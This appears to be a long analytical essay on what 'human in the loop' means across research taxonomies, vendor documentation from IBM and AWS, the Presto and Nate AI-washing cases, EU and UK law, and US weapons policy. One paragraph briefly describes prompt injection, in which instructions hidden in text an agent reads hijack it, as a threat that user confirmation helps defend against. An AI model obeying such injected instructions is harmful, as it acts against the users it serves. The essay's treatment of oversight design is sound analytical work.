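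In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) respond to the confusion by expanding the usual two concepts, in and on the loop, into 11 arrangements. They had pointed out in an earlier talk that people used "human in the loop" for driverless cars, missile defence and email filters alike. Singh's dissertation sorts such arrangements into oversight, delegation and teaming. In delegation, whoever is doing the task has to hand part of it over, whereas in oversight, the overseer chooses when to step in. This difference separates the fallback clerk, who receives claims from the agent, from a supervisor with a switch.

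The framework also covers AI that oversees people, such as software that blocks a suspicious payment made by a clerk. Singh and Szajnfarber call this arrangement AI under the loop. The framework's range helps engineers choose a design, but few customers will learn 11 arrangements, and the labels conflict with other people's. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains Singh and Szajnfarber's terms, the manager who set the cap would be "over the loop", but Baum and Laux would call the same manager "on the loop".

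*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of system by who is in control. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI makes the decisions and people guide or correct it. In an AI-in-the-loop system, people decide and the AI assists. The paper's example of the second kind is a doctor who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain. The software suggests reconsidering, but the doctor decides and would be treating the patient even if the software didn't exist.

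This distinction helps in deciding what to measure. If the software makes the decisions, its accuracy may be a reasonable measure, but if it assists someone else, it matters more whether the patients do better. The distinction does little to separate the people at the refund company, though, because Natarajan and colleagues' human-in-the-loop class includes both people who label training data and people who confirm live fraud alerts. The rater and the approving clerk therefore both belong to it.

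The meanings of the new terms have already begun to shift. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses "AI in the loop" for software that assists planners. It describes the human-in-the-loop alternative as AI that works by itself and passes exceptions or low-confidence cases to a person, which is fallback work. Another objection to such reversals, from Wilson and colleagues, is that putting the computer in the loop instead of the person still assumes that there is a loop.

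Chiodo and colleagues offer the most formal account. They use the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory: a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely halting the machine doesn't count as an output. This gives three classes:

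- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, but the machine computes the same function whoever is watching.
- In endpoint action, there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In computability theory, this is a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit. This is a Turing reduction.

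For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout the planning.

The definition of a real query is useful because it excludes questions whose answers don't affect the outcome. If the refund agent asks a clerk ten questions and pays the same amount whatever the answers, the clerk is only monitoring. But under this definition, a clerk who can only approve or refuse a payment is also only monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues equate monitoring with being on the loop, while Baum and Laux put the same clerk in the loop.

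The two accounts disagree because an oracle always answers immediately, so the formal model cannot represent a clerk who has gone home. While the clerk is away, a gate holds the refund until morning and a switch lets it go out, but the model classes both as trivial monitoring. The classification can also depend on what the agent does after the clerk answers. If a refusal makes the agent offer the customer a voucher, the clerk's answer selects between two outputs and becomes a real query.

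Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, since each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. They accept that such interaction also tires people and makes it harder to work out whose decision caused a bad result. Their example shows why mathematics alone can't determine the design. A person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions about a route but couldn't choose from a list of all 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible combinations of answers, even though one choice from that list would do the same job.

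They also admit that real products are hard to classify. The software might ignore or even invert a person's answers, so an outsider would have to analyse the program. Like Baum and Laux, they leave out training.

Wilson and colleagues propose keeping the loop metaphor for interactive learning and dropping it for deployed decisions. They would ask anyone who says "human in the loop" whether the phrase refers to learning or decision-making, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is for that effect. A rater who corrects the model as it learns could still be described as in the loop, but the company would have to say what the clerks and the manager do. This removes the most misleading ambiguity, where a person who trained the software seems to be supervising it. The proposal helps less if the company simply replaces "human in the loop" with "human oversight", which can be just as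 vague.

### The case for keeping the phrase

Arguably, context usually makes the meaning clear. Readers of a paper on active learning won't assume that the labellers can stop a payment, and they can tell from the word "simulation" in "human-in-the-loop simulation" that the aircraft aren't real. Researchers also need names for their fields, and the term will remain in thousands of existing papers whatever anyone recommends. The rival vocabularies differ on whether the approving clerk is "in" or "on" the loop, so switching to one of them would confuse readers who know another.

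This argument works well for specialists writing to one another. It works less well for an AI agent, because raters, testers, approvers and fallback workers can all contribute to the same product, and the customer doesn't know which of them a company means. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* extends the phrase to the whole life of a system, which would make the company's meaning even harder to identify.

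It therefore seems reasonable to keep the phrase in the names of research methods and drop it from claims about what protects a customer. For example, "A clerk must approve every refund above £200" is only one word longer than "There is a human in the loop", and it covers every question on the list except what record would prove that the clerk gave approval.

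## How product claims use the phrase

Vendors tend to define "human in the loop" broadly, because one introductory page has to fit many products. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* first describes a system in which a person "actively participates in the operation, supervision or decision-making". The next sentence is much broader, requiring only that people are "involved at some point in the AI workflow". The refund company could meet this second definition with raters who finished their work months ago, but to meet the first it needs a clerk at work while its agent pays customers.

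IBM then lists benefits that depend on a person being present at runtime. People can "pause or override automated outputs", catch errors before they do harm, and record why they overturned a decision. But under the heading "How does HITL work?", IBM describes supervised learning, RLHF and active learning, which are all ways of training a model and don't let anyone pause an output.

The drawbacks IBM lists are also mostly about labelling, such as the cost of labelling millions of images and the mistakes of tired annotators. It doesn't mention that a tired clerk reviewing payments might approve every one. A buyer who read the whole explanation could reasonably conclude that a model trained with RLHF includes a way for a person to stop it. IBM does say that human feedback can both improve models and act as a safeguard, but it explains only how people use feedback to improve them.

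### One phrase for three Amazon products

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses the phrase for three products that involve people at quite different times.

The documentation for SageMaker Ground Truth, an AWS service that helps companies label data, is titled *Data labeling with a human-in-the-loop*. People label the data before the model trains on it, so a buyer can't infer from the title that anyone monitors the finished model. People may not have labelled every example, because AWS also offers "automated data labeling" to reduce the cost.

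Amazon Augmented AI sends some of a deployed model's predictions to people for review. In a post about software that classifies people's incomes, AWS calls this a "human-in-the-loop workflow" for outcomes below a threshold. The service is for low-confidence predictions and random samples, according to *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, though a buyer might infer from the phrase that a person looks at every prediction. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it.

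Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates it with an assistant that books time off. When an employee asks for three days off, the agent displays the request and waits for the employee to click "Confirm". This is a gate, but the employee who made the request controls it. The employee can catch a wrong date or a misunderstood question, but nobody considers whether the employee should have the time off. A buyer who took "human in the loop" to mean an independent reviewer would be mistaken. If the refund company copied this design, customers would confirm their own refunds.

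Sometimes the person who made the request is the right one to confirm the agent's action. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions in text the agent reads to hijack it. An employee who never asked to cancel a holiday will probably notice if the agent asks them to confirm the cancellation.

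Bedrock Agents also has an option called return of control, in which the agent prepares a request and the company's own application carries it out. In AWS's example, an employee asks for three days off, and the agent confirms that five are available. The employee then changes the request to 100 days. The agent doesn't check the request again, so the application has to catch any error a person introduces after the first check.

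AWS lists return of control as a pattern for "human-in-the-loop confirmation", but notes that the application may validate, change or reject the request itself. Control can therefore return to another piece of software without anyone seeing the request.

### From "people trained it" to "people check it"

Each of these descriptions can be accurate for the developer who reads it but still mislead someone who encounters it later, who may think it describes a different arrangement of human involvement.

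The phrase's meaning shifts most easily from people helping to train a model to people checking its outputs. IBM makes this shift within a single explanation on an undated page. AWS (2021) advertised Ground Truth for "a variety of human-in-the-loop tasks", ranging from data annotation to "model review and customization". AWS was offering to help customers make their models more accurate and relevant. "Model review" sounds like supervision, but AWS did not promise that reviewers would see a deployed model's outputs before they took effect.

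The word "validation" is similarly ambiguous. In AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth customers*, Ori Goshen, co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, recommends "human validation, or a human in the loop" to steer models in the right direction. A developer will probably take this to mean feedback that improves the next version, but a bank that buys the model could think it means somebody has checked the answer on the screen.

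### From "tested with users" to "supervised in use"

Suppose the refund company has 20 clerks try its agent in a simulator, then advertises "human-in-the-loop testing". A salesperson shortens this to "human-in-the-loop AI" to fit on a slide, and the customer assumes that the clerks are still involved. Neither phrase is false, since the clerks did take part in testing, but the customer now believes the product has a gate or a switch that the company never built.

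This example is invented because a real, dated one was not available, and it is unclear how often vendors make such claims. Outsiders would find the mistake hard to spot because the company could produce a genuine test report showing that clerks were involved. A buyer would have to ask whether those clerks still do the same job now that real money is involved.

### From "someone can look at the log" to "someone approves"

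In an April 2025 post on confirming agents' actions, AWS says that human-in-the-loop interaction "can take many forms", including users approving actions and experts reviewing responses offline. AWS then says that this involvement, among other things, "validates agent responses before they go live".

Approval can do that, but offline review can do it only if the agent isn't in service yet or the company holds each response for review. AWS then explains approval in detail, so a developer who follows its instructions will get a real gate. But a manager who reads only the introduction could set up a weekly log review and think it provided the same protection.

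A post about claims-processing agents on AWS's blog for public-sector customers is more ambiguous. It answers the question "How do humans stay in control?" with a list of products that begins with observability, meaning software for recording and inspecting what an agent does. The list also includes a tool that can pause a process for approval, and the post describes gates for exceptional claims. An agency that bought everything on the list could inspect the agent's actions and also require approval before some of them, but one that bought only the observability software could only review actions afterward.

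### How fallback work operates

Customers may not be able to tell whether an answer came from the model or from a person doing fallback work, because both arrive as the product's output.

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) for human reviews of machine learning predictions* (2020) gives the example of software that looks for explicit nudity in images. A company could have people review every image to which the software gives a confidence score between 50% and 80%. Such a system might work like this:

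1. The model scores an image.
2. If the score is below 50%, the website publishes the image.
3. If the score is above 80%, the website removes the image.
4. If the score is in between, a person looks at the image and decides.
5. The website acts on the person's decision, and the company may save it as training feedback.

The reviewer is a gate for the image if the company builds its website to keep the image hidden during step 4. Otherwise, people may see the image before the reviewer does.

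To see how much the reviewers contribute, suppose the website receives 10,000 images a day. Suppose also that the scores are well calibrated, so that nine in ten of the images scored 90% really are explicit, and that reviewers are always right. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Images | Average score | Who decides | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 8,000 | 2% | Software | 160 explicit images published |
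| 50% to 80% | 500 | 65% | A person | None |
| Above 80% | 1,500 | 95% | Software | 75 harmless images removed |

Without reviewers, the website would have to decide the 500 doubtful cases itself. If it removed them all, it would be wrong about 175. The reviewers therefore look at 5% of the images and prevent 175 of 410 mistakes, or 43%. This is a very good use of their time, but the other 235 mistakes involve images that no person sees, so the website shouldn't claim that people review its images.

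Random samples can reveal some of these mistakes. If a reviewer looks at 100 of the 8,000 published images, the chance of finding at least one explicit image is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The website's operators would then know that they have a problem, but nearly all of the 160 explicit images would still be online.

Where to put the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a person always gets the answer right, a review costs c, a mistake costs L and the software has a probability p of being wrong. Review is worth paying for when

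p × L > c.

If a review costs the refund company £2 and a wrong payment costs £60, a clerk should review any payment with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. For a payment of £600, that chance falls to 0.33%. A single confidence threshold for all payments would send the clerk too many small ones or too few large ones.

The formula also requires accurate confidence scores. As with active learning, mistakes that the software is confident about rarely reach a person, so training on the fallback workers' answers may not correct those mistakes.

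### Presto and the missing order-takers

In some products, people have done too much of the work to be called a "fallback". One example was Presto Voice, which Presto Automation sold to take orders at American drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, set out its findings about the product in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

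In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered every order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The software couldn't process any order without the worker, whereas a fallback worker steps in only after software has failed.

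Presto also told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff, so an order could qualify even if a worker in Manila had typed it in. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that an average of 85% of orders needed no staff intervention at restaurants using its own technology. So at a typical restaurant with the original version, staff didn't intervene in about 85 of every 100 orders, but off-site workers entered all 100. With a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, off-site workers still entered about 70%.

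Presto's executives used the abbreviation "HITL" internally, but the company avoided it in its public claims. One executive wrote in January 2022 that "with HITL", accuracy was "not a major concern", treating the human workers as a strength of the product. A year later, another executive, referring to the same workers, objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

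Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The order, dated 14 January 2025, barred it from violating the same rules again and imposed no fine, and the SEC said it had considered Presto's financial condition. By then Nasdaq had moved to delist the company's shares. The charge over misleading statements required only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone. Still, several executives had warned that the terms were confusing, and Presto explained them publicly only after it learned of the investigation.

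Its next chief executive, Lefevre, who took over in 2024, wanted fewer people involved for a different reason. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Lefevre argued that workers stepped in too often and kept the AI from learning to handle unusual orders. Presto told restaurants testing a version called Pure AI that this version would probably do worse at first, then improve quickly.

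This argument has some merit. Like robots that learn by copying people, the software needs to encounter the situations that follow its own mistakes, and a worker who takes over early prevents those situations from arising. But the worker's correction is also useful training data, and an uncorrected mistake can leave a family with the wrong dinner. Presto could have let the software attempt each order in the background and compared its answer with the worker's. That would have revealed many of the mistakes without giving customers the wrong food, though it wouldn't have shown what customers would have said next.

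### Nate and the investor's good question

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on almost any retailer's website with one tap. The SEC alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI made the purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made nearly all of them by hand. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. Everything that follows about Saniger's conduct is an allegation.

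One investor asked how often "a human needs to get involved", the question a buyer should ask about fallback work. Saniger replied in February 2020 that the automation alone succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers and their main websites. In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The difference matters because people cost more than software. Suppose a worker earns £6 an hour and needs five minutes for each purchase, which comes to 50p, while the software costs almost nothing. If people complete 3% of purchases, labour averages 1.5p per purchase. If they complete all of them, it averages 50p, about 33 times as much, and that average doesn't fall as the company grows. An investor who believed the 3% figure when people were completing every purchase would have badly underestimated the company's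 labour costs.

An investor who tried the app could have received the right shoes without learning whether a person or software had bought them. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' later orders promptly. Nate allegedly hid the people in its tests to suggest that the app didn't need them, whereas another vendor might present people in a test as evidence that its product is supervised in use.

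A record of who completed each purchase would have been much more useful. Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and told people the data was a trade secret.

In June 2022, the technology publication The Information questioned how much AI Nate really used. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger then allegedly said Nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payments risk, data labelling, reinforcement learning and completing purchases in certain "edge cases".

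That list includes people who train a model, people who assess live payments and people who do fallback work. Even if all these roles existed, the word "only" could still make the statement false. Nate had started using bots, simple programs that worked on particular websites, in autumn 2021. According to the SEC, the app then began to complete a significant portion of purchases without manual work. To judge the 2022 statement, an investor would have needed to know what portion still required manual work.

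Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. In December 2025, MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported the plea and a $250,000 bond that allows Saniger to live in Spain. Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, and the court had scheduled a conference in the criminal case for 5 November. According to Quinn Emanuel, the criminal case was the first over false claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

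### Shops, robotaxis and home robots

Fallback work needn't involve deception, and companies and journalists can disagree about how much of it there is. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers take what they want and leave, while cameras and shelf sensors work out the bill. In April 2024, The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022. Amazon called this inaccurate, saying that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only the small minority of visits in which the software couldn't determine what someone had bought.

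In its reply, Amazon usefully distinguishes training feedback from fallback work, but it gives no figure for "a small minority." The two accounts might be easier to reconcile if many of the reviews happened after customers received their bills, or if the system improved after 2022. Checking this would require knowing what share of bills a person changed or completed before the customer was charged.

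Remote help for robotaxis raises the separate question of what the helper can do. Waymo says its cars send remote workers requests for information, for example about a blocked road, while the software continues to drive. In February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of these workers were in the Philippines and that they gave the cars guidance but did not drive them.

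Waymo's account suggests that the people who support its cars respond to requests from the car. A passenger who hears about this support might instead imagine somebody watching the road, ready to brake. The adviser may be very useful when the car is stuck, but can't help with a danger that the car hasn't detected.

Home robots can give the helper much more control. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said that owners could schedule a session with one of its experts if the robot didn't know how to do a chore. The expert guides the robot remotely, and 1X gets training data from the session, which the robot is meant to learn from. Because a stranger can see inside the owner's home during the session, it matters that 1X disclosed the arrangement and that the owner decides when it happens.

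### Is it humanwashing?

Wilson and colleagues compare humanwashing to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. They think a claim is probably humanwashing if it mentions a human in a decision process but the human has no evident effect.

Their best evidence that the effect needs proof is a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision-making tasks but improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person, and improve it when it wasn't. A more accurate refund agent could therefore make the clerk's involvement less helpful, or even harmful.

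This is a strong reply to the claim that adding a person always improves decisions, but a weaker one to a vendor who makes a narrower promise. Suppose the agent alone judges 90% of refunds correctly, the clerk alone 80%, and the two together 87%. The pair is less accurate than the agent, but the company may still save money if the pair refuses a few wrong payments of £900 that the agent would have made, and makes its extra mistakes on payments of £9. Average accuracy doesn't show this saving because it counts every mistake equally, whatever the amount.

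Wilson and colleagues say that claims about the safety of a human in the loop are so pervasive online that they dominate AI-generated search summaries. However, they don't measure how common humanwashing is or test what buyers believe after reading such claims. They propose surveying and observing the people who are supposed to intervene, partly to learn how often they overrule the AI. This research would be valuable, but it would reveal more about how those people work than about how products are marketed.

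The marketing wouldn't be difficult to study. Researchers could draw 200 product pages at random, have two people independently record whether each one explains what the human can stop, and then ask buyers what they think the human does. If 60% of the pages gave no explanation, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Intent would be harder to establish. Wilson and colleagues describe humanwashing as language meant to show a system in the best light, but a vague sentence on a website could just as easily come from a copywriter who didn't know the phrase's different meanings.

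Vendors could also object that they sell only components. AWS can't know whether a customer will put an expert, an intern or an automatic rule at the gate it provides. That seems a fair answer for AWS, but not for a company that sells a finished refund service and employs the clerks itself. A vendor might also correctly say that an effect can exist without published evidence, but the vendor usually has the data to show it.

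The bigger gap in the argument is that it covers only companies that exaggerate what people do. Presto and Nate were accused of exaggerating what their software did, which lawyers and regulators call AI washing. A company can understate its workers' role to one audience and overstate it to another. Investors like to hear that software does everything, because wages reduce profits, while customers may like to hear that a person will catch mistakes. In its pitch to investors, Nate promised purchases "without human intervention". After the press started asking questions, its founder allegedly began to talk about humans in the loop. A useful standard for product claims would have to cover both kinds of exaggeration.

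### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if somebody outside the company could discover that it is false. Besides answering the five questions about when a person acts and what they can stop, it should state:

- **Which product and action it covers.** A gate for refunds says nothing about rejected claims, and a test of last year's agent may not apply to this year's.
- **Who the person is.** In AWS's holiday example it is the employee making the request, at Presto it was an off-site contractor, and a buyer may be picturing an independent expert.
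- **What share of cases a person handles, and whom the company counts.** Presto's rate of "non-intervention" left out the people doing most of the intervening.
- **What happens if nobody answers.** The action might wait, go ahead or fail.
- **How many mistakes people catch.** The company should give the number of planted errors, how many of them people stopped, and when it ran the test.
- **Where the answers go.** Customers may want to know whether workers can see their data and whether the company trains its model on the results.

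The refund company might write: "In version 4 of our agent, one of our clerks must approve every refund above £200. These are 5% of all refunds. Unanswered requests stay unpaid. In September 2026, clerks stopped 240 of 300 wrong payments that we planted among their normal work. We don't use their decisions for training."

This description is longer and less flattering than "human in the loop", since it reveals that clerks missed 60 wrong payments and never see most refunds. A buyer can also test part of it without the company's help, by requesting a £250 refund late on a Friday and checking whether the money arrives before the clerks are back at work.

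## How policy texts use the phrase

Vague wording in a law affects what companies have to build, so a reader needs to know which person the law requires, when they act and what they have the power to do. Some of the best-known policies on human involvement specify this without using the phrase "human in the loop", and some that use the phrase don't.

### The EU's three definitions

In 2019, an expert group that the European Commission had set up published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The European Commission's summary page lists "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches" as ways to achieve oversight but doesn't explain them. The full guidelines, which are voluntary, define each one as a capability:

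- In the loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- On the loop: people can intervene while the system is being designed, and can monitor it in operation.
- In command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The first definition requires only that a person can intervene. Suppose the refund agent pays customers by itself, but a clerk has time to stop any payment. Under the guidelines, this clerk is in the loop. Baum and Laux would put the clerk on the loop, because the payments go out if the clerk does nothing.

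The second definition could cover an engineer who helped design the agent and now watches its weekly error rate but cannot stop a payment. The third can include the power to override a decision, so it overlaps with the first.

The expert group wrote that having a human "in the loop", intervening in every decision cycle, is often neither possible nor desirable. It also wrote that systems with less human oversight need more testing and stricter governance.

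### Oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not use "human in the loop". Article 14 instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only pays refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments could be.

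The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

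A well-designed switch can therefore satisfy Article 14 if somebody capable is watching. The article requires a gate only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has an exception for policing, migration and border control where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

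The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they look at the same poor photograph and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%.

Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer has to catch. Technical standards and court cases will therefore have to settle much of what "effectively" means. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

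### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

This rule has exceptions, so a person does not have to approve every important decision. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the customer has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The refund company might therefore be allowed to refuse instalments automatically and bring in a clerk, who could change the decision, only after a customer has received it and objected.

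The word "solely" also gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. In guidance revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that companies can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a token gesture doesn't count. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

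In SCHUFA, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Without this rule, the judges reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one when it had formally decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it hadn't made. Having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

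The court gave no number for "strongly", and agreement rates alone can't supply one. If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file and finding that the score is usually right. A better test would be to give staff some files with altered scores. If they followed the altered score in 95 of 100 files, it would be hard to argue that they were exercising judgment.

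The UK has since put a similar idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so token involvement is not enough. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention afterwards, with stricter limits for sensitive information such as health data.

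### Approval points and calls for control

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is more concrete. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. They should also check that the oversight remains effective, since people may come to trust an agent that has worked well so far. The refund company would still have to decide which payments need approval, but it would then have a list of checkpoints that someone could test.

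Political statements are usually much less specific. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

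The principle doesn't specify which humans must have control, or over what. A minister who can close a data centre, a developer who can retrain a model and a clerk who can refuse a payment all have some control over AI. "Always" could mean that a person approves each important action, or only that people can regain control after something goes wrong. This vagueness is understandable at the start of a negotiation, when governments have to agree on the aim, but a company would need more detail to design an approval screen.

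### What US weapons policy requires

The most persistent confusion concerns the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. Both versions require that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they do not require a human in the loop.

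The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The directive permits both, but most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the military fields them.

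These approvals are gates, but the officials approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone fires it, without knowing what it will be aimed at. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks.

The directive also requires the weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. This creates a gate only when the engagement can't be completed within those limits. Operators must also have clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off.

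Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the Pentagon directive intentionally omits "human in the loop". Horowitz led the office that rewrote the directive, so this is good evidence of what its drafters meant, but not a neutral assessment of whether they chose well. According to Horowitz, human judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force, which an accountable person can make without approving each shot.

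The Phalanx gun, which has protected US Navy ships since 1980, has an automatic mode for attacks with too many missiles for a person to handle. A commander authorises the use of the system, and an operator switches on the automatic mode. If the gun then fires at five missiles, the operator's single decision covers all five.

Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch and that no one can overrule. Horowitz considers the requirement met because a commander has authorised force and an operator has launched the missile. The operator controls the launch but not the missile's later choice of target.

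It is less clear how such a missile meets another of the directive's principles, that the military must be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Perhaps the military could comply by withdrawing the missile from service after it hits the wrong aircraft, but that would be too late for the people on board.

### How people misread the directive

Military officers have made the mistake too. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones. In 2021, Pelini said the military had no authority "to have a human out of the loop" because existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Allen replied that Pelini was "simply wrong". No Pentagon policy contained such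 a requirement, and the directive even exempted some defensive systems of this kind from senior review.

Pelini may still have been describing real practice. According to a Pentagon press release from the same occasion, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), the rules of engagement for small drones required a human in the loop. Rules of engagement tell forces when they may shoot, and commanders can make them stricter than the directive. Such a requirement can apply to one operation and not to the next, even when the weapon and the directive stay the same.

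The Pentagon's statements have been inconsistent. In 2024, its chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Two years later, an official told the news site NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports this statement without mentioning that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

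Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar mistake in *Losing the Loop*, an article for the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution. They write that the directive "mandates human involvement in all operational engagement(s) of AI-based systems". They support this by saying that designers build the system, commanders authorise its use, and operators must monitor its performance.

The sentence first refers to involvement in each engagement, but a designer's work is over before the engagement starts, and a commander may have authorised a whole mission. Only the operator would be present and, as with Horowitz's missile, may be unable to do anything after launch. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover all AI-based systems.

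Earlier in the article, Annett and Giordano warn that greater autonomy shifts authority towards the earlier stages of design and authorisation, which makes responsibility harder to trace. This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the directive guarantees human involvement in every engagement.

These misreadings can do harm in two ways. Allen and Horowitz worry that officers will avoid useful weapons that the policy allows. The public may also believe in a protection that doesn't exist. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon mentions Directive 3000.09, which prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. A reader who thinks the directive requires a human in the loop would think it makes the agreement much more restrictive than it does.

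### The nuclear exception

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

This covers more than the president's decision. "Informing" would include judging whether a radar warning is real, and "executing" would include passing on the order. But the review doesn't specify who must be involved or what they must be able to do. An officer who can reject a false alarm would be in the loop, but so might one who must press a key to forward every alarm and can't stop a false one.

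Horowitz finds the wording awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive. Decisions to use them are also rare, and the president has a known place in the process, so the loop is easier to locate than in a battle with hundreds of drones.

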